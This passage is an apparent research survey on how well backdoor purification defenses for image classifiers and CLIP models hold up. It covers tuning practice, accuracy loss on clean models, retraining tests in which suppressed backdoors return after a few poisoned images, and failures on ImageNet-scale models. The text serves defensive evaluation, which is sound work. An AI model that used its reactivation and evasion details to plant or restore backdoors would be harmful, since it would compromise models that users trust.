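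The argument for using default settings is that a defender without the trigger can't measure ASR and so can't tune on it. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes tuning on known poisoned models as arguably a "supervised defense" scenario. Xu and colleagues report that BackdoorBench's code picks ANP's pruning threshold using ASR on the test set. When they replaced this with a rule that never uses ASR, the accuracy drop from applying ANP to a model without a backdoor rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

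A method's default settings also give it an advantage on CIFAR-10 and similar data if its inventors chose them after seeing ASR on CIFAR-10.

Lukas and Kerschbaum propose a compromise between the two positions. Their defender uses the trusted data to plant a BadNets backdoor in the suspect model, tries more than 20 configurations of each defense, and keeps the one with the lowest ASR among those that reduce accuracy by at most 2 points. The defender repeats the search for each dataset, network and tuning-set size, then uses the chosen settings against every attack. Schneider and colleagues later reused the ImageNet settings from this search.

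The next table shows how the tuned defenses did against BadNets when the tuning set was 5% of the training data. Pivotal Tuning, which Lukas and Kerschbaum introduce, pushes the model's features away from their old values while keeping its weights close to the originals.

| Defense | CIFAR-10: residual ASR (%) | ImageNet: residual ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Tuning | 3 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 9 | 10 |
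| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 62 |
| Fine-Pruning | 60 | 91 |
| NAD | 98 | 63 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but most of the gaps are probably too wide to be due to chance. NAD and Fine-Pruning still failed after tuning, even against the type of attack used to tune them, so poor defaults can't be the only reason such methods fail. By contrast, NAD was among the best defenses in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, which did not limit how much accuracy a defense could lose. Even with no attack, it left the networks there at 68.3% accuracy on average, about 12 points below their undefended level. Under a 2-point limit, it might have looked much weaker.

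Results with default settings therefore show how the published code is likely to perform on a new model, but they are poor evidence that a method can't work there. To judge whether it can, a benchmark has to put the same effort into searching for each defense's settings and keep the test triggers out of that search.

The attacks also have default settings. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that Fine-Pruning removed a BadNets backdoor triggered by sunglasses but failed when the same backdoor was trained with different hyperparameters, because clean images then also activated the backdoor neurons.

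### What papers should report

Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, standard deviation, interquartile range and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for repeated runs. The coefficient of variation is misleading for a good defense. A defense with a mean ASR of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points has a coefficient of 1, while one with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points has a coefficient of only 0.2, even though it is worse and less predictable.

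They also ask authors to:

- release their source code;
- choose datasets, networks and attacks for variety instead of number, and include both easy attacks and an adaptive attacker;
- compare defaults with defaults, or else tune every defense equally;
- report run time against a run without the defense on the same hardware;
- report clean accuracy when the defense runs on a model with no backdoor.

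*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) also calls for results over several random seeds and attention to overhead. Neither list requires an accuracy budget. Lukas and Kerschbaum set theirs at 2 points and knew of no other paper on backdoor defenses that specified one.

Testing the defense on a clean model may be the most useful addition to purification benchmarks, and most of the surveyed papers don't discuss it. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, I-BAU left average accuracy at 39.6% on models with no backdoor, about the same as on backdoored models. Almost all of the lost accuracy therefore came from running the defense at its default settings, not from removing a backdoor.

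Xu and colleagues quantify this test by training a "twin" of each backdoored model with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poison (at most ten images, because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero). They run the same defense on both models and call the accuracy the twin loses the "tare", after the weight of an empty container. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the tare of seven of the eight defenses ranged from 0.13 points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU. The eighth, ABL, usually destroyed the twin's accuracy.

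The twins also revealed a fault in the benchmark. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which improves accuracy. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack, BackdoorBench's configuration schedules the first reduction for the epoch at which training stops, so the rate never drops. Fine-tuning then completes the training and appears to improve the model. On WaNet's twins, three tuning methods raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points. They read 48 defense papers in full and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on results affected by this fault.

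Even a correct clean accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIFAR-100 example in which distance-driven detoxification reduced the ASR of an Input-Aware backdoor to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so picking the worst of 100 classes exaggerates the loss somewhat, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop that large every time. Because the classes are equal in size, a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can offset. The paper therefore recommends reporting the largest loss in any class alongside ASR and overall accuracy.

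## Retraining tests on purified models

A residual ASR near zero doesn't show whether purification erased what the network learned about the trigger or only cut the link between the trigger and the target label. In the running example, the model would stop classifying a frog with a white square as a bird in either case, but in the second, some neurons would still respond to the square. A small later change to the weights could then restore the link.

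### A few triggered images are enough

In 2024, Min and colleagues tested whether purified models keep a low ASR after retraining, an ability they call "post-purification robustness". In their procedure, the Retuning Attack, they retrained each model for five epochs and measured ASR again. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 training images, of which 1 to 10 carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The rest were clean, to keep accuracy from falling.

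The table shows the paper's results for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, with the number of triggered images in the retraining set in brackets. PAM is the paper's own defense, described below.

| Model | Mean ASR before retraining (%) | BadNets (5): ASR after (%) | Blended (1): ASR after (%) | SSBA (10): ASR after (%) | LC (2): ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
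| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 3.90 | 2.69 | 3.31 | 8.31 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| FT+SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |

With the Blended attack, a single triggered image among 1,000 raised the ASR of the FST model from 0.81% to 99.87%. Its clean accuracy stayed at about 93.9%, so a user who checked only accuracy would have missed the rise in ASR. Min and colleagues report an average ASR recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

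A few backdoors did not come back. At a 1% poisoning rate, retraining raised the ASR of Blended after ANP only from 0.29% to 0.82%. With ResNet-50, the ASR of BadNets after I-BAU returned to 17.94%, compared with 100% in the table. A method's robustness to retraining therefore depends on the attack and the network, as its residual ASR does.

### Why the clean model is essential

Training on enough triggered images plants a backdoor in any network, so a high ASR after retraining means little without a comparison. The never-backdoored model shows how much of the ASR comes from new learning. Five epochs of retraining on five images with a white square barely raised its ASR, but completely restored the BadNets backdoor in the models purified by all five existing defenses. This difference is evidence that the purified models had kept something from the original attack.

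The test works only when the number of triggered images falls within a narrow range. Min and colleagues found that as few as 10 BadNets images would significantly raise a clean model's ASR on CIFAR-10, so the test could no longer separate the two cases. The right number also varies with the attack, and they used 10 to 35 triggered images on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

Exact purification is a less neutral comparison because it trains the model to give triggered images their correct labels. Retraining then has to undo this as well as teach the attacker's label, so a low ASR could come from learned resistance to the trigger instead of the absence of any trace of the backdoor. The same applies to defenses that train on reconstructed triggers.

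A second control would help separate a leftover backdoor from side effects of the defense. ANP removes neurons and FST starts with a random classifier, and either change might make any network learn a new trigger faster. A researcher could test this by taking one of the twins that Xu and colleagues use to measure lost accuracy, which never had a working backdoor, then purifying it and retraining it on the same triggered images. Xu and colleagues point out that research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model, already uses a model retrained from scratch as its reference.

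An earlier experiment measured training time instead of the final ASR. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a clean model needed 15 epochs on data with 1% BadNets poison to reach an ASR of 81.9%. Backdoored models that had been through a defense passed that level in 3 to 6 epochs.

### The path back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain the quick return with linear mode connectivity, which concerns how a network's error changes along a straight line between two sets of weights. They mix the backdoored and purified weights in varying proportions:

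$$\Theta(t)=(1-t)\,\Theta_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,\Theta_{\text{purified}}$$

The mixed model is the purified model at *t* = 1, the backdoored model at *t* = 0, and their average at *t* = 0.5. Its error is then measured on clean images and on triggered images.

On clean images, the error hardly rises anywhere along the line between the purified and backdoored weights, so a model can move back toward the backdoored weights with little loss of accuracy. On triggered images, ASR climbs from nearly zero to nearly 100% along the line, but where it climbs depends on the defense. For the existing defenses, it passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mix. For exact purification, it was still at most 2% at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

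Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary purification stops too soon, when ASR is low but the model is still close to the backdoored one along this path. But retraining need not follow a straight line, and a pattern across half a dozen methods could have other causes. A better test is to push a model further along the path and see whether it resists retraining.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) does this. It fine-tunes the backdoored model on clean images and on BTI-DBF's reconstructions of triggered images, all with correct labels. Before each update, it takes a temporary step of length *ρ* from the current weights Θ back toward the original backdoored weights Θ<sub>0</sub>:

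$$\tilde{\Theta}=\Theta+\rho\,\frac{\Theta_0-\Theta}{\|\Theta_0-\Theta\|_2}$$

PAM computes the gradient of the loss at these temporary weights and uses it to update Θ. The temporary model responds more strongly to the trigger than the current one, so its gradient can still be large when the current model already gives the right labels. Training continues until the temporary model, which is one step closer to the backdoor, also classifies the reconstructed images correctly. FT-SAM uses a similar two-part update, but its temporary step goes in the direction that most increases the loss.

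| Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | Backdoored model: accuracy (%) | PAM before retraining: accuracy / ASR (%) | PAM after retraining: accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | 94.57 | 92.68 / 2.24 | 92.35 / 4.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 92.03 | 92.25 / 1.41 | 91.65 / 3.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5% | 94.14 | 92.38 / 1.23 | 91.79 / 4.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 5% | 89.60 | 87.76 / 1.43 | 86.42 / 4.52 |
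| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5% | 78.83 | 75.56 / 0.21 | 75.53 / 0.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5% | 73.10 | 68.23 / 1.56 | 67.74 / 7.48 |

These averages cover BadNets, Blended, SSBA and, on CIFAR-10, LC. According to the paper's text, average ASR after retraining is below 4.5% on all three datasets, but the results for Tiny ImageNet are worse than that. SSBA's ASR returned to 14.26% there, compared with 2.72% for a clean model, and PAM had already lowered accuracy by almost 5 points.

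The direction of PAM's temporary step seems to matter, which supports Min and colleagues' explanation. The reconstructed images alone don't explain PAM's advantage, because BTI-DBF trains on the same kind of images and its backdoors came back. When Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF's images with sharpness-aware tuning, which takes a temporary step in a different direction, ASR after retraining was above 92% for all four attacks.

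Raising the step size *ρ* improves robustness but lowers accuracy. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered ASR after retraining from 33.29% to 2.69% and accuracy before retraining from 94.03% to 93.34%. At 0.9, ASR after retraining was 0.30% and accuracy before retraining was 91.99%. ASR before retraining was only 6.33% at 0.1, so a trade-off curve based on ASR before retraining would make that setting look much safer than it is. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, *ρ* was 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender wouldn't know which attack to expect, so they would have to choose *ρ* based on a limit on accuracy, as the paper also suggests.

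### A harder set of attacks

Another group (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the retraining test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They added several attacks that make triggered and target-class features overlap, including SIG, Narcissus, Adaptive-Blend and Refool, which uses a reflection as its trigger. In the table, SAU is related to I-BAU, and BI-BAU is the paper's own method.

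| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean ASR before retraining (%) | Mean ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
| Fine-tuning with the real triggers | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |

PAM still did better than the other existing methods, but much worse than in its original tests. Its ASR after retraining was 82.50% for Refool and 72.66% for Narcissus. The new attacks are not the only reason for the worse results. The ASR for BadNets returned to 58.10%, against 3.90% in the tests of Min and colleagues, so the two setups must differ in some way that matters. Some of the averages also include backdoors that purification never removed, such as Blended, which still had an ASR of 82.60% after BTI-DBF and before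 any retraining.

Even a defender with the real triggers didn't always succeed. Refool's ASR rose from 2.60% to 70.80% after retraining. The backdoor could have survived, or Refool could be easy to learn from a few images. Zhu and colleagues write that clean models resisted retraining, but their table doesn't give clean-model results for each attack, and the result for Refool would settle the question.

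BI-BAU trains on images altered to resemble the suspected backdoor, with their true labels. Like PAM, it pushes the weights away from the backdoored model, using a penalty that shrinks as the weights most relevant to those images change. In a test on four attacks, removing this penalty and a limit on the alterations raised average ASR after retraining from 5.50% to 74.62%. This further supports the distance explanation, although the experiment removed both parts together.

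Moving a model further from the backdoor can reduce its clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also built attacks that train triggered images to have the same features as the target class. Against these attacks, BI-BAU kept average ASR after retraining to 7.70%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points.

### Comparing activity inside the network

Retraining tests detect a leftover backdoor indirectly, by measuring how quickly it returns. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) instead look for it in the network's activity. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) measures how closely the purified model's response to triggered images resembles the backdoored model's.

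They first find the neurons in the backdoored model whose activity changes most when the trigger appears. They then record the activity of those neurons on triggered images in the backdoored, purified and clean models. For each layer *l*, a standard similarity measure compares the purified model with the backdoored one (*S*<sub>pur</sub>) and the clean model with the backdoored one (*S*<sub>clean</sub>). The coefficient averages the rescaled similarity over *N* layers:

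$$\text{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{pur}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.85 after purification and 0.40 in a clean model, the layer contributes (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.75. Calculating the score requires the trigger and a clean model, so only a researcher can do it.

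Across seven attacks and six defenses, the coefficient stayed high in many models whose ASR was close to zero. FST scored notably high, while SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU scored lower. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly interrupts the backdoor by reinitializing the final layers. This fits FST's aim of separating triggered frogs from birds, since a separate group of triggered frogs can exist only if the extractor still detects the trigger. Retraining then mostly has to teach the classifier which label to give that group.

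They also found that attackers can reactivate many purified backdoors without retraining, though the same approach partly works on clean models. For most attacks, reactivation succeeded more often when the coefficient was higher.

However, the coefficient is a poor guide to the retraining test. Zhu, Wei and colleagues calculated a version of it for their BadNets models, using a sigmoid function that gives a clean model a score of 0.5 instead of 0. ANP scored high, at 0.62, but its ASR after retraining was only 3.6%. BTI-DBF and SAU scored 0.16 and 0.17, yet their ASRs rose back to 88.6% and 96.9%. Similar activity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a backdoor to return quickly.

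Traces of a backdoor can also remain in the weights. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* identifies the few directions of weight change that encode the backdoor, then measures how much of the change along them, by squared size, remains after a defense. Four older defenses, including fine-tuning and ANP, left at least 93%, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. The measure favors OrthoPurify because it works by removing such directions.

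### Who would retrain a purified model

Retraining tests matter even though an attacker who can retrain a model could simply plant a new backdoor, because the user may do the retraining. People often fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint on their own data, and an attacker might slip images containing the trigger into that data. One Blended image in 1,000 would do little to a clean model, but it could restore a backdoor that purification had only suppressed. With the old backdoor in place, the new attack needs fewer poisoned images and is harder to notice.

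This scenario is narrow. The attacker has to get the old trigger into the user's data with a suitable label, and the tests cover only retraining on the original task with the original classes. A user who adapts the model to different classes replaces the final classifier, so the old target label may no longer exist.

Fine-tuning on entirely clean data is more common, but there is less evidence on it. Every retraining set that Min and colleagues used contained at least one triggered image, so their results can't show whether a backdoor would return without one. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor for pretrained image encoders that stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model, but the attacker hides that backdoor deliberately, and a defender's purification may not leave a backdoor in the same condition. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which introduces a purification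 method for language models, leaves later fine-tuning and relearning to future work.

A benchmark could fill this gap by adding a retraining run with no triggered images. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a realistic sequence for language models: a clean-up round on the original task, then fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Measuring ASR after each round would show whether ordinary fine-tuning undoes the purification. It also makes sense to measure ASR after quantization, which slightly changes the weights by storing them at lower precision to save memory.

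## Larger image models and datasets

Most of the evidence so far, including most of the retraining tests, comes from small networks on 32 × 32 images. On larger datasets and pretrained models, several purification methods that do well on CIFAR-10 leave the backdoor working or destroy the model's accuracy. A few methods do better than on CIFAR-10, so the ranking changes too.

### Tiny ImageNet and a pretrained transformer

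Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset in BackdoorBench, has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, but the images are only 64 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues found lower DERs on it, which could come from weaker attacks, surviving backdoors or greater losses of accuracy.

These results are for PreAct-ResNet18, whose clean accuracy of 57.81% is so low that few people would download it. BackdoorBench also includes ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention, as language models do with words. ViT-B/16 reaches 76.98% clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network, reaches 66.11%. The leaderboard includes defense results for both networks, but the paper compares defenses only on PreAct-ResNet18.

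Min and colleagues wanted a more accurate model for Tiny ImageNet, so they used the pretrained Swin Transformer. They enlarged the images to 224 × 224 pixels and planted each backdoor by fine-tuning Swin on poisoned data for ten epochs. The table compares their results with those for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over the BadNets, Blended and SSBA attacks at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%.

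| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: accuracy / ASR (%) | Tiny ImageNet, Swin: accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.6 / 90.8 | 85.2 / 95.4 |
| I-BAU | 90.8 / 12.4 | 80.5 / 75.0 |
| FT+SAM | 92.1 / 17.9 | 81.2 / 58.5 |
| NGF | 91.1 / 7.9 | 78.6 / 45.4 |
| FE-tuning | 91.7 / 6.6 | 71.5 / 0.0 |
| FT-init | 93.5 / 39.9 | 80.4 / 1.9 |
| FST | 93.2 / 0.5 | 79.7 / 0.2 |

(The paper prints an average ASR of 70.02% for I-BAU on Swin, but its nine results average 75.02%.)

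FT-init had by far the highest residual ASR on CIFAR-10, but on Swin it removed the backdoor almost as well as FST and kept slightly more accuracy. The ASRs of I-BAU, FT+SAM and NGF rose from below 20% on CIFAR-10 to between 45% and 75% on Swin. The three methods that worked on Swin all start with a new, randomly initialized classifier.

Every method lost more accuracy on Swin. The loss rose from 1.4 points to about 5.5 for FST and from 3 points to almost 14 for FE-tuning. A user who could accept an average loss of at most 5 points would therefore have to choose FT-init over FST. The losses might be larger on other tasks, because Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet and Swin had already learned useful features for its classes before the attack.

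Weak settings may explain part of the failure of FT+SAM and NGF. Min and colleagues ran both for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, but on Swin they ran them for only 20 and used much lower learning rates. Stronger settings would probably have reduced accuracy further, though, and the two methods had already lost 4.0 and 6.6 points. FST used the same low learning rate as FT+SAM and needed only 15 epochs.

The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. FT+SAM reduced SSBA's ASR to 0.02% at a 5% poisoning rate but left Blended's at 91.37%. The tests covered only these two attacks and BadNets because no others worked on Swin.

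### Collapse on ImageNet-1K

ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Abad and colleagues tried three purification methods on it, and none gave a usable result. AIBD did not finish within 10 hours, and NAD and I-BAU reduced accuracy almost to zero. The next table compares NAD and I-BAU with three defenses of other kinds. Trap and Replace needs control of training, as does Metasift, while BadExpert is designed to detect triggered inputs. Without a defense, the networks averaged about 71% accuracy, and the three attacks that worked had an average ASR of about 74%.

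| Defense | Accuracy with no poison (%) | Accuracy at 0.5–20% poisoning (%) | ASR at 0.5–20% poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 0.1 | 0.1 | 42.9–50.0 |
| I-BAU | 1.2 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.1–4.4 |
| Trap and Replace | 14.7 | 12.4–14.6 | 1.6–11.7 |
| BadExpert | 78.7 | 76.7–76.9 | 57.3–69.0 |
| Metasift | 70.9 | 70.8–71.1 | 0.1–1.4 |

NAD and I-BAU did the same damage to models with no backdoor, so the attack was not what ruined them.

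The ASR for NAD probably has nothing to do with the backdoor, though it could be mistaken for partial success. With 1,000 equal classes, a model that gives every image the same label has an accuracy of 0.1%. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise, so an average of 50% would mean that half of the ruined models had settled on the target class. NAD also had an ASR of 50% on unpoisoned models. Its one different result, 42.9%, is three-sevenths to one decimal place, which fits an average of scores that are all either 0% or 100%.

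I-BAU shows again how DER can reward a ruined model. Its average ASR fell by about 73 points and its accuracy by about 69, which gives

$$\text{DER}\approx\frac{1+0.73-0.69}{2}=0.52$$

This is slightly better than the score for doing nothing, although the model now gets about 98% of ordinary images wrong.

The default settings may be far too strong for ImageNet, but better settings can prevent the collapse in accuracy without making the method effective. When Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned NAD under their 2-point limit, BadNets still had an ASR of 63%.

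On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defense that kept accuracy high and ASR low, and it did so on all four networks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%, so anyone choosing a defense from those results would have rejected it. But Metasift requires the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a checkpoint can't use it.

A defense can perform worse on a different network even when the dataset stays the same. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% and an accuracy of about 63% with DenseNet-121, but an ASR of about 51% with ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defenses kept accuracy high on the convolutional networks but significantly reduced it on ViT-B/16. MNIST contains only small images of handwritten digits, so the size of the dataset can't explain the drop.

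The ImageNet-1K experiments also lack a working clean-label attack. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the training set, so poisoning every image in the target class would fall short of the lowest poisoning rate in the experiment, 0.5%. Narcissus and AdvDoor both failed on ImageNet-1K even without a defense, although AdvDoor had worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-100.

### A backdoor that took half a million clean images to remove

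A larger tuning set might allow repair with less loss of clean accuracy. Schneider and colleagues measured how much clean data a defender would need to remove their universal backdoor. In their main tests, where four defenses left ASR at 70% or more, the defender had 1% of the training set. This was about 12,800 images, a quarter the size of the entire CIFAR-10 training set.

The defenses became even less effective as the attacker poisoned more images. Fine-tuning lowered ASR by 9.8 points with 2,000 poisoned images, 1.0 point with 5,000 and 0.2 points with 8,000. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 finding that fine-tuning works well at a 10% poisoning rate, because even 8,000 images are 0.62% of the ImageNet-1K training set.

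The attack gives similar classes similar trigger patterns, but a simpler attack was just as hard to remove. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class its own random patch, in the style of BadNets. With 8,000 poisoned images, this attack had an ASR of 100% before the defenses and at least 98% after each of them.

The number of target classes may matter more than the design of the trigger. Neural Cleanse can't single out a class if all of them are targets. Lukas and Kerschbaum reduced the ASR of a single-target BadNets backdoor on ImageNet to 10% by fine-tuning with weight decay. But they used 5% of the training data, so the two experiments differ in more than the number of targets.

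Schneider and colleagues then gave the defender more clean data and raised the learning rate. Fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images, to remove the backdoor completely within the 2-point limit. Checking that many images by hand would take more than 1,400 hours at ten seconds each. A defender with that much trusted, labeled data might prefer to train a new model.

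The 40% figure comes from one ResNet-18 model with 2,000 poisoned images and one purification method. A user who could accept a larger loss of accuracy would probably need less data. FST might also need less, since it worked with as few as 50 images on CIFAR-10, but Schneider and colleagues did not test it. They planted universal backdoors in models with up to 6,000 classes but ran the defenses only on ImageNet-1K.

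### Purifying CLIP

CLIP is a widely used pretrained model that learns from pairs of images and captions instead of class labels. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. For a batch of *N* pairs, let *u*<sub>j</sub> be the vector of image *j* and *v*<sub>j</sub> the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle u_k,v_j\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

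The loss is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and replacing their captions with ones that mention the target class.

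In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models from scratch on 3 million image-text pairs, of which 1,500 (0.05%) were poisoned with the target label "banana". They then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 clean pairs to try to remove the backdoor, but fine-tuning with the ordinary CLIP loss left it almost intact.

Their method, CleanCLIP, adds a second loss, 𝓛<sub>self</sub>, that handles images and text separately:

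$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

The second loss has the same form as the first, but it pairs each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. In the running example, if the encoder learns to represent pictures by their visual content, the vector for a frog with a white square should move closer to the vectors for other frogs. The weight *λ* controls the strength of purification.

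Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ASR, on ImageNet-1K, in percent. The last column is for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images.

| Attack | Undefended | CLIP loss only | Second loss only | CleanCLIP | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 99.8 | 13.1 / 0.9 | 18.1 / 10.5 | 40.9 / 0.0 |
| Blended | 18.3 / 99.5 | 17.8 / 99.0 | 11.1 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 9.8 | 41.3 / 0.0 |
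| WaNet | 18.8 / 99.2 | 17.9 / 98.0 | 12.8 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 0.1 | 40.4 / 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 19.3 / 83.6 | 18.4 / 70.1 | 13.4 / 0.9 | 19.0 / 11.1 | 41.4 / 0.2 |

Used alone, the second loss removes the backdoor but also weakens the link between images and captions that zero-shot classification relies on. Combining the two losses preserves nearly all the accuracy and leaves an ASR of about 10% for three of the attacks. In a test with Blended, raising *λ* from 0.5 to 8 steadily lowered ASR with little effect on accuracy, so the default value of 1 was not the best trade-off.

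An accuracy of 19% is very low for a pretrained model, so Bansal and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's public CLIP checkpoint, which had been trained on 400 million pairs and had 59.6% zero-shot accuracy. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned with BadNets, which raised ASR from 0% to 94.6% and lowered accuracy to 58.4%. Purifying the model with 250,000 clean pairs reduced ASR to 17% and accuracy to 57%.

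#### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning turns CLIP's image encoder into a classifier for one set of classes, so its 41% is not a zero-shot accuracy. It looks like the best option in the table, but it only suits someone who wants such a classifier, has labels for it, and doesn't need to keep CLIP's ability to work with arbitrary captions.

The amount of labeled data affected accuracy much more than ASR. With 5,000 labeled images, five per class, ASR for BadNets was already zero, but accuracy was 12.43%, lower than the zero-shot model's. With 10,000 images, accuracy rose to 21.88%.

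Some effect of the trigger remains inside the encoder after purification. Bansal and colleagues measured the squared distance between the encoder's vectors for 500 images with and without a Blended trigger. It averaged 0.4 in a clean CLIP model and 1.62 in the backdoored one. CleanCLIP reduced it to 0.57 and supervised fine-tuning to 0.71, although the supervised model had the lower ASR. A retraining test would show whether the larger remaining distance makes the supervised model's backdoor easier to restore.

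#### Patterns that differ from CIFAR-10

Most defenses on small classifiers remove BadNets more easily than Blended, but CleanCLIP with only 10,000 clean pairs showed the reverse. It left ASR at 53.0% for BadNets and 27.5% for the label-consistent attack, which also uses a patch, compared with 5.9% for Blended and 0.16% for WaNet. Using 50,000 pairs lowered the ASR of BadNets only to 50.3%, while 100,000 pairs lowered it to 10.5%.

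Fewer poisoned examples also made the backdoor easier to remove. With 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, BadNets had a base ASR of 95.26%, and CleanCLIP cut it to 2.38%. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, residual ASR was 7.7%. When Bansal and colleagues kept the 1,500 poisoned pairs but shrank the training set to 500,000, residual ASR rose to 24.66%. These poisoning rates run from 0.0025% to 0.3%, mostly below the range of the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the two sets of results may describe different parts of the same curve of residual ASR against poisoning rate.

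The source of the clean data had a large effect on attack success rate, and the better source depended on the attack. With 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, CleanCLIP left the rate at 29.31% for BadNets and 0% for Blended. With pairs from SBU Captions, the rates were 2.5% and 19.74%. Zero-shot accuracy fell from about 19% to 15% in both cases. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the new captions differed too much from those in pretraining. A user who downloads a checkpoint often has no clean sample of its original training data and would probably see a similar loss of accuracy.

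#### Later tests of CleanCLIP and its rivals

Bansal and colleagues had purified only models trained with the standard CLIP loss. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) tested CleanCLIP on models trained with several objectives on 3 million and 6 million pairs. CleanCLIP failed to remove the backdoor from models trained with stronger objectives, even after an extensive search for good settings. The objective is fixed before a user downloads the checkpoint, so the user can't avoid this problem by tuning the defense.

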